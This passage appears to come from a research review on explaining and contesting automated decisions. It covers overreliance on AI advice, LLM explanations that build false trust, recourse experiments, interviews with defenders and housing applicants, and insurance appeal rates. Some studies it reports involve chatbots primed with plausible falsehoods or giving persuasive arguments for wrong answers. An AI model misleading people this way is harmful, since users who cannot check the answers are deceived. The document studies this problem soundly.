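Daish and colleagues took the prisoners' profiles from the Broward County records and changed them so that each criminal history appeared equally often with Black and white prisoners and with men and women. They used no real AI system. They made the recommendations right half the time and generated the charts at random, half showing high bias and half showing low bias. Neither the recommendations nor the charts could help a participant work out whether a particular prisoner would reoffend, so any benefit had to come from the chart making people more careful.

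| | Alone | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the recommendation | | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white prisoners (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap between men and women (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |
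| Usability (0–100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The chart didn't make people more accurate, and the small drop in agreement could easily be due to chance. Agreement includes following both right and wrong recommendations, but the averages imply that people followed about 49% of the wrong recommendations without the chart and 47% with it.

Daish and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. For each participant, they calculated the gap between results for Black and white prisoners, and the gap between results for men and women, ignoring which group did better. These gaps were smallest with the chart, and the differences between conditions were statistically significant on seven of their ten measures.

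The unequal number of decisions is a serious problem for this conclusion. A participant working alone judged only four Black and four white prisoners. Someone with no bias could easily be right about three of one group and two of the other, which counts as a gap of 25 points. With 16 prisoners in each group, chance differences mostly even out. The chance row in the table gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, and the reported gaps are no larger. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but this calculation suggests that they could explain the whole improvement.

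The same problem affects the finding that people denied parole more accurately with the chart. On average, 45% of the prisoners a participant turned down when working alone went on to reoffend, compared with 63% with the chart. But half the prisoners reoffended and people working alone were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The 45% probably comes from averaging participants' individual percentages, each based on a handful of denials.

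The chart more clearly reduced usability. Participants rated the version with it significantly less usable than the other two, although having to make 32 decisions with it may have contributed. After watching an introductory video, they correctly identified how biased the system was 65% of the time, and which group it disadvantaged 60% of the time. A chart of the system's overall bias gives a reviewer reason to doubt every recommendation, but doesn't show which ones to overturn. Explanations showing that a different race would have changed an individual prediction helped Dodge's participants more directly.

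### Advice from language models

A language model can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer, including a wrong one. People who ask a chatbot about credit law or benefit rules often can't check the answer themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tried to reproduce that situation. The study recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave them answers to very difficult maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether each of eight answers, four of them wrong, was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

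There were five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text that some models generate before they answer. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what the big AI companies show their users. For the other two groups, a second model wrote an explanation afterwards, arguing for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

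| Participants saw the answer and… | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| the reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| a summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. Traces led people to accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, and one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four percentage points. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against, as Bansal's pilot study would suggest, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that participants accepted about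 half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying for anyone who wants faithful explanations. After each question, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for only 57% of the reasoning traces but for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which were written by a different model that had no part in producing the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2024), in which people trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones if they saw only one kind, as a borrower does who receives a single letter.

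The refused applicant might paste her letter into a chatbot and ask whether the lender was right. A one-sided answer could repeat that 30% is above average, which is true of the figure in her file but not of her actual figure. An answer that argued both sides might suggest that she check the figure. However, this example extrapolates well beyond exam questions, and unlike Palod's participants, she has card statements that can show whether the figure is right.

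Links to sources may also reduce overreliance. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in such studies open the sources to inspect the evidence.

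People's habits and attitudes also seem to affect overreliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot that the researchers had primed with plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much tended to skip reading the task and copy whole paragraphs, and sometimes accepted a false statement after hesitating over it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people who like AI are worse at noticing its errors, and that this attitude is a better predictor of missed errors than demographic differences are. General warnings may not be enough to fix this. In another study that *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes, a warning lowered people's trust in AI as a source of information but didn't reduce the influence of its false claims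 on their reasoning.

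## Experiments on changing or challenging an outcome

Researchers who want to help refused applicants get a better result next time have mostly written software and seldom tested it on people. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) report more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals. A 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, cited in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), found that only 21% of studies had tested their method on users and 7% had compared several methods in user tests. One reason is that a realistic test is hard to stage. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), such a test needs people who feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a matter affecting their own lives.

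### Following advice or working from reasons

Upadhyay and colleagues compared counterfactuals with "reason codes", a ranked list much like the principal reasons in a loan refusal. Participants played career counsellors helping students who had been rejected for an internship. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a formula that participants never saw decided who was accepted. Participants read feedback from the hiring manager, then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, each of which added one star.

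The feedback was either a counterfactual or a set of reason codes. The counterfactual showed a set of star ratings that would have got the student the internship. The reason codes ranked the three most important skills but didn't show how many stars the student needed.

A good plan had to succeed quickly, because the students in the story were struggling to pay their rent and would have to drop out if evicted. Participants earned five cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and one cent for one that took three. The formula and the feedback did not include the timetable, just as a lender's model does not include a borrower's childcare. In some tasks, the courses the counterfactual recommended fitted into two semesters. In others they took three, although one of the seven successful combinations took only two.

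Upadhyay and colleagues expected counterfactuals to produce more successful plans, but the counterfactuals did not. They then tested whether a feature attribution (a bar chart of how much each skill mattered) or two counterfactuals side by side would outperform the reason codes. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so the average times they report show roughly what share took three.

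| Experiment | Feedback | Successful plans | Slow plans when the timetable fitted | Slow plans when the timetable clashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (100 people) | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 0% | 90% |
| | Reason codes | 77.2% | 8% | 47% |
| 2 (100 people) | Feature attribution | 81.0% | 9% | 62% |
| | Reason codes | 79.2% | 6% | 52% |
| 3 (102 people) | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 0% | 95% |
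| | Reason codes | 72.3% | 1% | 36% |

Most people who saw a counterfactual copied it, even when this put the student's home at risk. People who saw reason codes were more likely to look at the timetable and settle for courses in the second most important skill. The bar chart seems to have led people back to the top skill, since some wrote that that skill was worth almost twice as much as the others.

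Two counterfactuals produced clearly more successful plans than reason codes. When only one of the two clashed with the timetable, they also produced fewer slow plans (13% against 34%), because people could pick the other one. Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to the tasks where every recommendation clashed, arguing that no algorithm can know everything relevant about a person's life. This is reasonable, but the share of slow plans leaves out the plans that failed, which were 28% with reason codes and 12% with two counterfactuals. A borrower who would rather wait a few months than risk a second refusal might sensibly choose the counterfactuals.

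About three-quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the alternative over the reason codes. They liked the exact numbers in the counterfactuals, but the same numbers led them to the slow plans.

The reason codes in these experiments were more useful than those in a real refusal letter would be. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the skills by their weight in the formula, so the list showed which course would help any student most. The refused applicant's letter lists card use first only because she loses the most points there compared with the average applicant, so she can't tell from it where she could most easily gain seven points. The participants were also advising invented students, not dealing with a refusal of their own.

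### Which plan people would follow

Software that searches for the closest counterfactual assumes that people prefer to change as little as possible. Two measures of distance are common. Sparsity counts how many facts change. Proximity adds up the sizes of the changes, after dividing each one by the range of values that fact can take. Suppose that applicants' incomes span 100,000, their card use 100 percentage points and their time in a job 35 years. The refused applicant could reach 60 points in these ways:

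| Plan | Sparsity | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 14,000 more | 1 | 0.14 |
| Use 14 points less of her card limits | 1 | 0.14 |
| Earn 6,000 more and use 8 points less | 2 | 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 |
| Stay in her job for another three and a half years | 1 | 0.10 |

Software that minimised proximity would advise her to wait three and a half years for the loan.

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, asked whether people's preferences follow these measures. They recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan and had no other loans. Participants submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as their education, rank at work, working hours and English test score. Two weeks later they learned that an imaginary lender's AI system had refused them. Each person then received five plans for getting the loan, drawn from the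 profiles of 4,057 other people. One plan changed the fewest facts, one had the smallest total change, and the other three were chosen at random.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. Tominaga and colleagues discarded 72 plans with changes that participants considered impossible, which left 1,738 ratings.

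Neither measure of distance was detectably related to how reasonable the explanation seemed to people. People were less willing to act on larger plans, but beyond a certain size, further increases made no difference. A lender could therefore use distance to keep its advice modest, but not to choose between two ambitious plans. Ratings also varied a great deal from person to person.

Participants' comments suggest why small changes didn't make an explanation more convincing. One participant, whose plan was to telework for two to four hours a day instead of up to two, called this "almost same" and gave it the lowest rating. Others blamed themselves when they saw a long list of changes. Another, whose plan involved rising from ordinary employee to company president, gave it the highest rating because "the career is too different".

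The sceptic was right, because the imaginary lender refused any loan worth more than a quarter of the applicant's annual income, and every participant had applied for a third. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the plans so that people would consider other changes, and never disclosed the rule, so none of the plans gave the real reason for the refusal. Teleworking more would not have got anybody the loan, and a promotion would have worked only by raising their salary. The experiment shows that some people will find a fault in themselves to fit an explanation that has nothing to do with the decision, although it was not designed to test false explanations, and long lists were no more convincing on average than short ones.

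The ratings record what people said they would do about an imaginary loan, and they would probably do less about a real one. In *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*, Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima (2025) have since proposed a measure that accounts for how relevant each fact is to the decision, which would improve on the teleworking advice. However, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had yet seriously benchmarked, in computer tests or in studies with people, the functions that estimate how much effort a plan takes.

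A lender could ask each applicant which changes she can make instead of guessing. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an interactive tool called GAM Coach that does this. Its users preferred the personalised plans to the standard ones, but the tool could also confuse them. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) quotes the tool's evaluation as finding that it sometimes produced "counterintuitive recourse plans". Chromik's participants had the same difficulty when a fact didn't always change the result in the same direction.

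### Learning from repeated feedback

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested what people learn from several explanations, whereas most loan applicants get only one. Players in their game ran a zoo for aliens and chose how much of each of five plants to feed them. A good diet made the pack grow and a bad one made it shrink. After every two feedings, players saw what they had chosen and a counterfactual choice that would have worked better. The game had six such rounds, followed by a questionnaire.

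Only three of the plants affected growth. The aliens grew faster with more of plant 2, but only if they also got one or two units of plant 4 or at least four units of plant 5. Players therefore had to discover that the effect of one input depended on the others, which people find difficult in models of loan risk too.

Kuhl and colleagues recruited the 100 players on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them one of two types of counterfactual. Some saw the closest choice that would have given a better result. The others saw a "plausible" one, which the software could pick only from combinations in the model's training data. Players learned more about the real pattern from the closest counterfactuals, although Kuhl and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The two groups rated their explanations similarly afterwards. The researchers suggest that people find an alternative plausible when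 it resembles what they actually did, regardless of the data.

Kuhl and colleagues had already found that closest counterfactuals were better than no explanation in a separate experiment with the same game. This is some of the best evidence that counterfactuals can teach people how a system behaves. But a player makes 12 choices, loses nothing by experimenting and can feed the aliens any combination of plants. A borrower may apply twice in a year and can't change her income to see what happens. Players also start with no beliefs about alien diets, whereas borrowers have firm ideas about what a lender should care about. The closest counterfactual might therefore teach a borrower the lender's rule well and still be useless as a plan for getting a loan.

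### Who decides the appeal

Recourse experiments all assume that the original refusal was correct. The refused applicant, however, was judged on a false figure. Advice to cut her card use to 16% makes no sense when she uses only 10%, and if she applied again, the same figure would lead to a second refusal. She needs an appeal, and experiments on appeals have mostly studied what kind of process people want.

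People subject to an algorithm's decision generally want a person to review it. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) think this is because people expect that they can influence a human reviewer and so improve their chances. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also preferred human review more strongly.

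If that explanation is right, the preference is weak evidence of which reviewer makes fewer mistakes, because an applicant whom the lender rightly refused has as much reason to want a reviewer she can persuade as one who was wrongly refused. People who ask for human review to gain more influence may not get it, since a loan officer who sees the system's score may well accept it, as the experiments on overreliance showed.

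It is also unclear whether people think a human reviewer gives them more influence. The two forms of appeal that Yurrita and colleagues tested got almost the same ratings for influence, but only the one without a human reviewer let Kim add information. A clearer test would compare four versions, varying whether the reviewer is a person or a system and whether people can add information.

People may value the power to correct a decision more than any particular reviewer. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups divided things among their members. Participants thought the result was fairer when they could correct or appeal it.

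Opinions about fairness don't determine how a reviewer should work. In analysing the Australian consultation, Lyons and colleagues ask which rules a human reviewer should follow in making a new decision, and whether the reviewer may rely on the information the algorithm used. Few submissions considered these questions. The refused applicant's outcome depends on the answers. A reviewer who applies the 60-point threshold to her recorded card use of 30% has to refuse her again, while one who asks for her card statements will approve her.

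Organisations designed their existing complaints procedures to catch human errors and biases, and Lyons and colleagues doubt whether these procedures will suit opaque systems. Only a few of the submissions acknowledged that human review is slow and expensive and adds biases of its own. Lyons and colleagues mention Almada's proposal for a trusted third party to check decisions automatically with its own algorithm. This could expose a bad model, but it would not help the refused applicant if the third party received the same file, which contains the mistake.

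### Measuring objections

Testing whether explanations help people contest decisions requires an experiment in which some decisions are wrong, the participants are the people affected, and the researchers count well-founded objections. Experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues included wrong outputs, but the cases weren't about the participants. Tominaga's participants received refusals of their own, but they only rated the plans that came with the refusals. None of these experiments had participants write objections that somebody then judged. Yurrita and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers still had to create methods for evaluating whether their proposed explanations help people contest decisions.

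A direct test could combine the personal refusals in Tominaga's study with the deliberate error in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's. Volunteers would submit real information about their finances and apply for a real payment, say £20, so that they would have a reason to object if refused. A formula like the lender's would award the payment to anyone with 60 points or more. A week or two later, every volunteer would receive a refusal.

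Half the refusals would be correct. For the other half, the researchers would take people who had earned the payment and change one figure in their file by enough to bring the score below 60. They would then assign people in each half at random to one of four letters. If the refused applicant took part, she would read one of these:

| Letter | What she would read | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
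| No reasons | The refusal alone | Nothing |
| Principal reasons | Card use, length of employment, income | The fact that is wrong, but not the figure |
| Counterfactual | Her application would have succeeded with an income of 58,000, or with card use of 16% | A clue if it concerns card use, nothing if it concerns income |
| Recorded data | Income 44,000, card use 30%, three years in job | The wrong figure itself |

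Every letter would come with the same objection form and instructions, so that the form couldn't explain differences in who objected. Two people who didn't know which letter a participant had received would then sort the responses. An objection would be valid if the person had been wrongly refused and identified the false figure, and groundless if the person had been rightly refused. A wrong refusal that produced no valid objection would count as a missed error, whether the person stayed silent or complained about something else. Complaints about something else should also be counted separately, since a careful reviewer might still discover the false figure. At the end, the researchers would explain what they had done and pay everyone they had wrongly refused.

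Interpreting the results would require all three outcomes. If one letter led to equal increases in valid and groundless objections, it would have made people more willing to complain without helping them tell a wrong decision from a right one.

This version of the experiment favours the list of recorded data, because every error is a false figure. Freiesleben and colleagues think evidence that the model never considered can also justify a reversal, so some participants could have savings that should count under the scheme's rules but that the formula ignores. Others could face a formula that penalises a protected characteristic. The list might show someone that her savings are missing. It probably wouldn't show her that the formula penalises people of her race, but a counterfactual about race would.

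### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose that 20% of wrongly refused people make a valid objection when they get no reasons, and that a better letter would raise this to 30%. A small experiment could easily miss the difference. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. The number of people needed for each letter is approximately

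n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of valid objection, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 20% and 30%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² = 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

All 290 must be people who were wrongly refused, since only they can make a valid objection. Another 290 who were correctly refused would let the researchers detect a similar change in groundless objections. That makes 580 people for each letter and 2,320 for all four.

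| Aim | Wrongly refused people per letter | Total for four letters |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 20% to 30% | 290 | 2,320 |
| The same, with a stricter test because three letters are each compared with no reasons | 390 | 3,120 |
| Detect a rise from 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 8,720 |

Each additional type of error would need its own groups of wrongly refused people. The starting rate of 20% is also a guess, and a pilot study should replace it. If half of the people given no reasons objected successfully, detecting a rise to 60% would take about 380 people per letter.

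These sample sizes are large for the field but feasible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 people over four experiments. Palod and colleagues tested explanations from language models with groups of 25, which is enough to reliably detect a rise from 20% only if it reaches about 56%. Upadhyay and colleagues needed only about 100 people per experiment because each person did several tasks with both kinds of feedback. That wouldn't work here, because anyone who had found one false figure would check every later letter for another.

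Some volunteers will not return after the refusal. The researchers should count them as not having objected, because a bad letter might make people give up. If the researchers analysed only those who returned, a letter that discouraged people from coming back could look successful.

Making half of the refusals wrong reduces the number of participants needed but exaggerates the share of objections that are justified. Suppose that with one of the letters, 30% of wrongly refused people make a valid objection and 10% of rightly refused people make a groundless one. In the experiment, three out of four objections would be valid. If a real lender refused 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, it would receive 30 valid objections and 90 groundless ones. Its reviewers would learn to expect most objections to be groundless. This is a good reason to add a second stage in which loan officers read the objections,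 with or without the original score, and decide which refusals to reverse.

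## Interviews with affected people and their advocates

Experiments can measure how many wrongly refused people object, but not why the rest don't. Researchers have interviewed people about this, and many of the obstacles they found arise before anyone reads an explanation.

Lyons and colleagues used the Australian submissions to work out the steps in contesting a decision. People have to know that a decision has been made about them and that they can contest it. They need enough information to judge whether they have grounds. They then need a way to request a review, someone has to carry it out, and they have to learn the result, which they may be able to challenge in turn. The submitters, mostly from universities and companies, wrote little about what an explanation should contain and nothing specific about how to request a review.

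### Knowing that there is something to contest

Even people with a lawyer may not find out that software played a part in their case. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 13 public defenders, who represent Americans too poor to hire a lawyer, and four technical or legal specialists who help them. The interviews covered programs that police and forensic laboratories use against defendants, mainly facial recognition and software that interprets mixed DNA samples. A court makes the final decision, but the lawyer, like anyone advising a refused borrower, has to find out whether the program was wrong about this person.

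Several participants thought the police had deliberately hidden their use of facial recognition. One explained that after the software lists possible matches, an officer can pick one, a witness can then identify that person from six photographs, and the case file may mention only the witness. In DNA cases, the report can show that software was used. A traditional report gives the chance that a random person would match the sample, such as one in five billion. The software compares two accounts of who left the DNA, and its report might state that the evidence is five billion times more likely under one than under the other. A lawyer who doesn't know the difference won't realise that there is a program to question.

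People who deal with a public office alone may miss its decision. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people pursue housing and land in two places. Around Boston, they interviewed six applicants for housing assistance, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff. Near Chennai, in southern India, they met 20 applicants from the Irula, a marginalised indigenous community, most of whom wanted a deed to the land for a house. They also interviewed six officials and three people from a non-governmental organisation (NGO) that helps the Irula. People made all these decisions without algorithms, but Karusala and colleagues chose the subject because governments are developing algorithms for similar decisions.

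The Boston housing authorities sent letters by certified mail, generally allowed ten days for a response, and removed people from the waiting list if they didn't reply in time. One applicant had been checking on her application for about a decade when staff told her that her name was gone and she should reapply. A deputy director said few people answered letters inviting them to object before a denial, and wondered whether the letters had reached them. In Chennai, officials sometimes claimed that they had never received an application, which meant there was no decision to explain. The NGO's coordinators learned to keep a copy and have an official sign and date it at every visit.

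### What people want to know

Few researchers have asked affected people what they would need to contest a decision. Vaccaro and colleagues did so for content moderation, but Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear whether those findings apply to public services. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, they therefore interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term guests, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain.

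Each participant read a news story about their own city using AI to find illegal holiday rentals, then a letter in which the city accused them of illegal holiday rental. The city warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. Finally, they saw an information sheet about the system, including a made-up feature attribution in which, for example, the street code added 3.87 to the risk and the report being anonymous added 2.5. Amsterdam had designed a real system like this but had not put it into use by January 2024, so participants were imagining their reactions.

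All 21 participants most wanted to know why the system had picked them out, and the feature attribution didn't satisfy them. One asked for the rule they had broken and added, "Don't give me these numbers." Participants reasoned that if they had broken the rules, they would accept the warning once they saw proof. If they had a licence, they could send it in. If they had never rented out the home, they would have to prove that they hadn't, and only in this case did some of them want to question the system itself.

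The numbers couldn't help with any of this because they showed why the system had flagged a home as suspicious, while the city was accusing the owner of a specific breach, which would be proved by something like an advertisement or a booking. Loans are different because the score itself determines the decision and the lender has no separate proof to produce. For the refused applicant, the nearest equivalents to such proof are the figures in her file and the 60-point threshold.

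Schmude et al. (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, distinguish descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative explanations of the norms and reasons for using it. Many of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed asked for the policy behind the decision so they could check their own conduct against it and check that the system's criteria were based on it.

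How much else they wanted depended on what they knew about AI. The researchers sorted them into three equal groups by AI literacy, and these were the general tendencies:

| Participants | Information they thought they could use | What they might contest |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI literacy | Why the city had flagged them | The decision, the policy, the lack of proof, the legality of using AI |
| Medium, or high without experience of AI fairness | The same, and what data the system used | The same, and bias, discrimination or privacy |
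| High, with experience of AI fairness | All of this, and the feature attribution, the model and its development | All of this, and the weights, the choice of features or the development process |

Probably only two of the 21 participants belonged in the last row. Even people who knew a lot about AI were often unsure how to use technical details in an objection. Nine participants had a background in computer science or engineering, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and posters at their own institution. If a feature attribution did little to help this group, it will probably help most people who claim benefits even less.

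This seems to conflict with the experiment on Kim's loan, in which explanations clearly raised ratings of informational fairness. But those participants were rating how a bank treated someone else, while the people renting out their homes had to think about how they would defend themselves. An explanation that makes a good impression may still not help them do that.

### A person to speak to

Participants generally preferred a human reviewer. They thought an AI system could not change its output, while a person could answer unusual questions and handle unclear cases. They wanted someone who would listen, and many thought the reviewer should be an expert in AI. One participant suggested that the city contact people before issuing any warning, explain why the system had flagged them, and discuss it with them.

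Participants agreed that it wasn't their job to correct an AI system's mistakes, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions on their behalf and would know about similar cases. Some preferred to join other people who had received the letter, especially to challenge the system itself. One said that if nobody else they knew had received one, they wouldn't start by trying to discredit the AI. This is sensible, because a person who sees only a single decision can't spot a pattern of errors, as a group can, that would be evidence against the model.

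### Winning without understanding

One of the Boston applicants had immigrated from El Salvador and was losing her home after neighbours complained about her young son. The housing authority refused to give her priority, but she appealed and won. When Karusala and colleagues asked whether she knew in the end why it had refused her, she replied, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager had understood the refusal and guided her through the appeal. She hadn't wanted to appeal because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to cause trouble, and she said she wouldn't do it again.

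Karusala and colleagues call people like this case manager intermediaries. Huang and Grote suggested that a case worker could help people question a model. Here the case manager did nearly all the understanding, and she also had to persuade the applicant to use what she had understood. A clearer letter might not have persuaded the applicant.

Intermediaries also know which facts count. A Boston lawyer said that tenants about to lose their housing often apologise and promise that it won't happen again. A lawyer would instead tell the hearing officer that the tenant is in treatment for anxiety and depression and that her doctor will review her medication, which may be enough to save the tenancy. The tenant already knew these facts, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, but needed someone to tell her that they mattered.

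In other cases, people understood a decision and objected to the rule. Several women in Chennai could not get widow's cards because their husbands had disappeared and they had no death certificates. The district's chief official had turned them down repeatedly. When they went to his office as a group and attracted press attention, he issued the cards at once.

If intermediaries do much of the work of understanding and contesting decisions, developers could write explanations for them. A counsellor who sees many cases has more reason than a claimant to learn what a feature attribution means. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes a project that designed an interface to help social counsellors understand and contest the results of a system for detecting welfare fraud. The researchers studied what counsellors needed to know, drew up requirements, and evaluated rough and detailed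 prototypes.

Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* suggests that organisations ask applicants whether they want an intermediary, instead of only printing contact details, and that explanations show which information an applicant should present differently on appeal. It also suggests asking for more information when an algorithm scores a case close to the threshold. If the lender did this for everyone within ten points, it would ask the refused applicant for more evidence before turning her down at 53, and her card statements would reveal the mistake. But if the lender had made a worse mistake and recorded her card use as 76%, she would have scored 30, too low for it to ask her for more evidence.

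### What public defenders lacked

Public defenders have legal training and the power to demand evidence, so their difficulties suggest what other advocates would face. The people Jin and Salehi interviewed couldn't get much of the information they wanted about the software.

| Information they wanted | Why they couldn't get it |
|---|---|
| Records of software bugs | In one case, the company had none |
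| All the matches from a facial recognition search | Police had to keep only the first eight of about 200 |
| Accuracy in conditions like those of the case | One defender knew of no tests of gunshot detection among large buildings and loud traffic |
| DNA results under the defence's account of events | Laboratories often ran only the prosecution's |
| Source code, or the program itself | Companies claimed trade secrets |

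Asking a laboratory to rerun the DNA software resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues want for borrowers. But some laboratories told prosecutors about such requests, which revealed the defence's strategy. A borrower who put what-if questions to a lender's model would have a similar problem if the lender recorded her questions and expected a dispute.

All the public defenders said they needed expert witnesses to explain the software to judges and jurors, and many also relied on experts to identify flaws and decide what to request. Participants described jurors who took DNA evidence as conclusive and judges who assumed that DNA software was as reliable as traditional tests. But many experts work for the software companies or the government, and independent experts are overworked. In one defender's area, courts paid experts only after a case ended, and few would work on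 those terms. One defender whose office had its own experts said it made an enormous difference, but most offices can't afford them.

Public defenders are short of time too. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 minor or 150 serious cases per lawyer each year. In New Orleans, caseloads once left some defenders with about seven minutes per client.

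When defenders got close to a serious challenge, the prosecution sometimes withdrew the software evidence or offered a better plea deal. Defenders usually had to accept because it was best for the client, so they learned nothing about the software's reliability that could help the next client. A lender could similarly approve a persistent applicant and keep using the same model.

### Whether it would change the result

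Affected people and their advocates repeatedly ask for the data behind the decision, the rule applied to it, a person to speak to, and help from someone who knows the system. Meeting these requests might get more wrong decisions reversed, or it might mainly make people feel better treated. The interviews can't show which, because nobody compared similar people who did and didn't get what they asked for.

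An advocate can matter even to someone with no grounds to contest a decision. One Boston tenant accepted that she had no legal defence when the housing authority ended her voucher, but still wished she'd had an advocate at the intimidating hearing, for the sake of her dignity. Dealing with a person can also make matters worse. Near Chennai, housing applicants dealt with people throughout, including officials who wanted bribes and a village leader who, residents said, delayed their housing because they hadn't supported him in an election.

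The evidence that intermediaries help is the most persuasive, because interviewees describe cases where they changed the outcome. But Karusala and colleagues found many of their applicants through lawyers, case managers and the NGO, so people who gave up alone, or won alone, are probably underrepresented. Lawyers may also choose cases they expect to win, so if their clients won 60% of appeals and everyone else won 20%, part of the gap could come from that choice. To measure the effect of having a lawyer, a legal aid office with too few lawyers could choose clients by lottery from everyone who asked for help, then compare how many people in each group got their decisions reversed, including those who never appealed.

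## Notices, appeals and reversals in deployed systems

Insurers, social media platforms and regulators publish figures on millions of refusals, far more than researchers could ask people about. They most often report the share of appeals that succeed, which is easily mistaken for the share of decisions that were wrong.

### How to read a reversal rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, patients appeal 100 of the refusals and the insurer reverses 80. It has reversed 80% of the appealed refusals but only 8% of all refusals, and nobody has reviewed the other 900. If its reviewers made no mistakes on the appeals, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 were right, to 98%, if all 900 were wrong.

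Applying the 80% to the other 900 would be reasonable only if the appeals were a random sample of refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would leave fewer mistakes among the 900. But some people don't appeal because they are ill, short of time or unaware that they can. Scholars Strategy Network, an association of American academics, reports that patients earning $25,000 a year are nine percentage points less likely to appeal than those earning $100,000. Insurers seem unlikely to be that much more accurate about poorer patients.

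A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was a mistake. A doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal, or the insurer may have given in because a dispute would cost more than the treatment. Reviewers can also uphold wrong refusals, particularly if they see the original recommendation before they decide.

Experts can avoid most of these problems by checking a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. Regulators seldom do this because it is expensive.

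### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Nearly all of these plans require prior authorisation for some services, meaning that the insurer must agree to pay before the patient is treated. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals and at least partly succeeded in 80.7% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed, at least in part, about 380,000 refusals, or roughly 9% of all refusals, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged.

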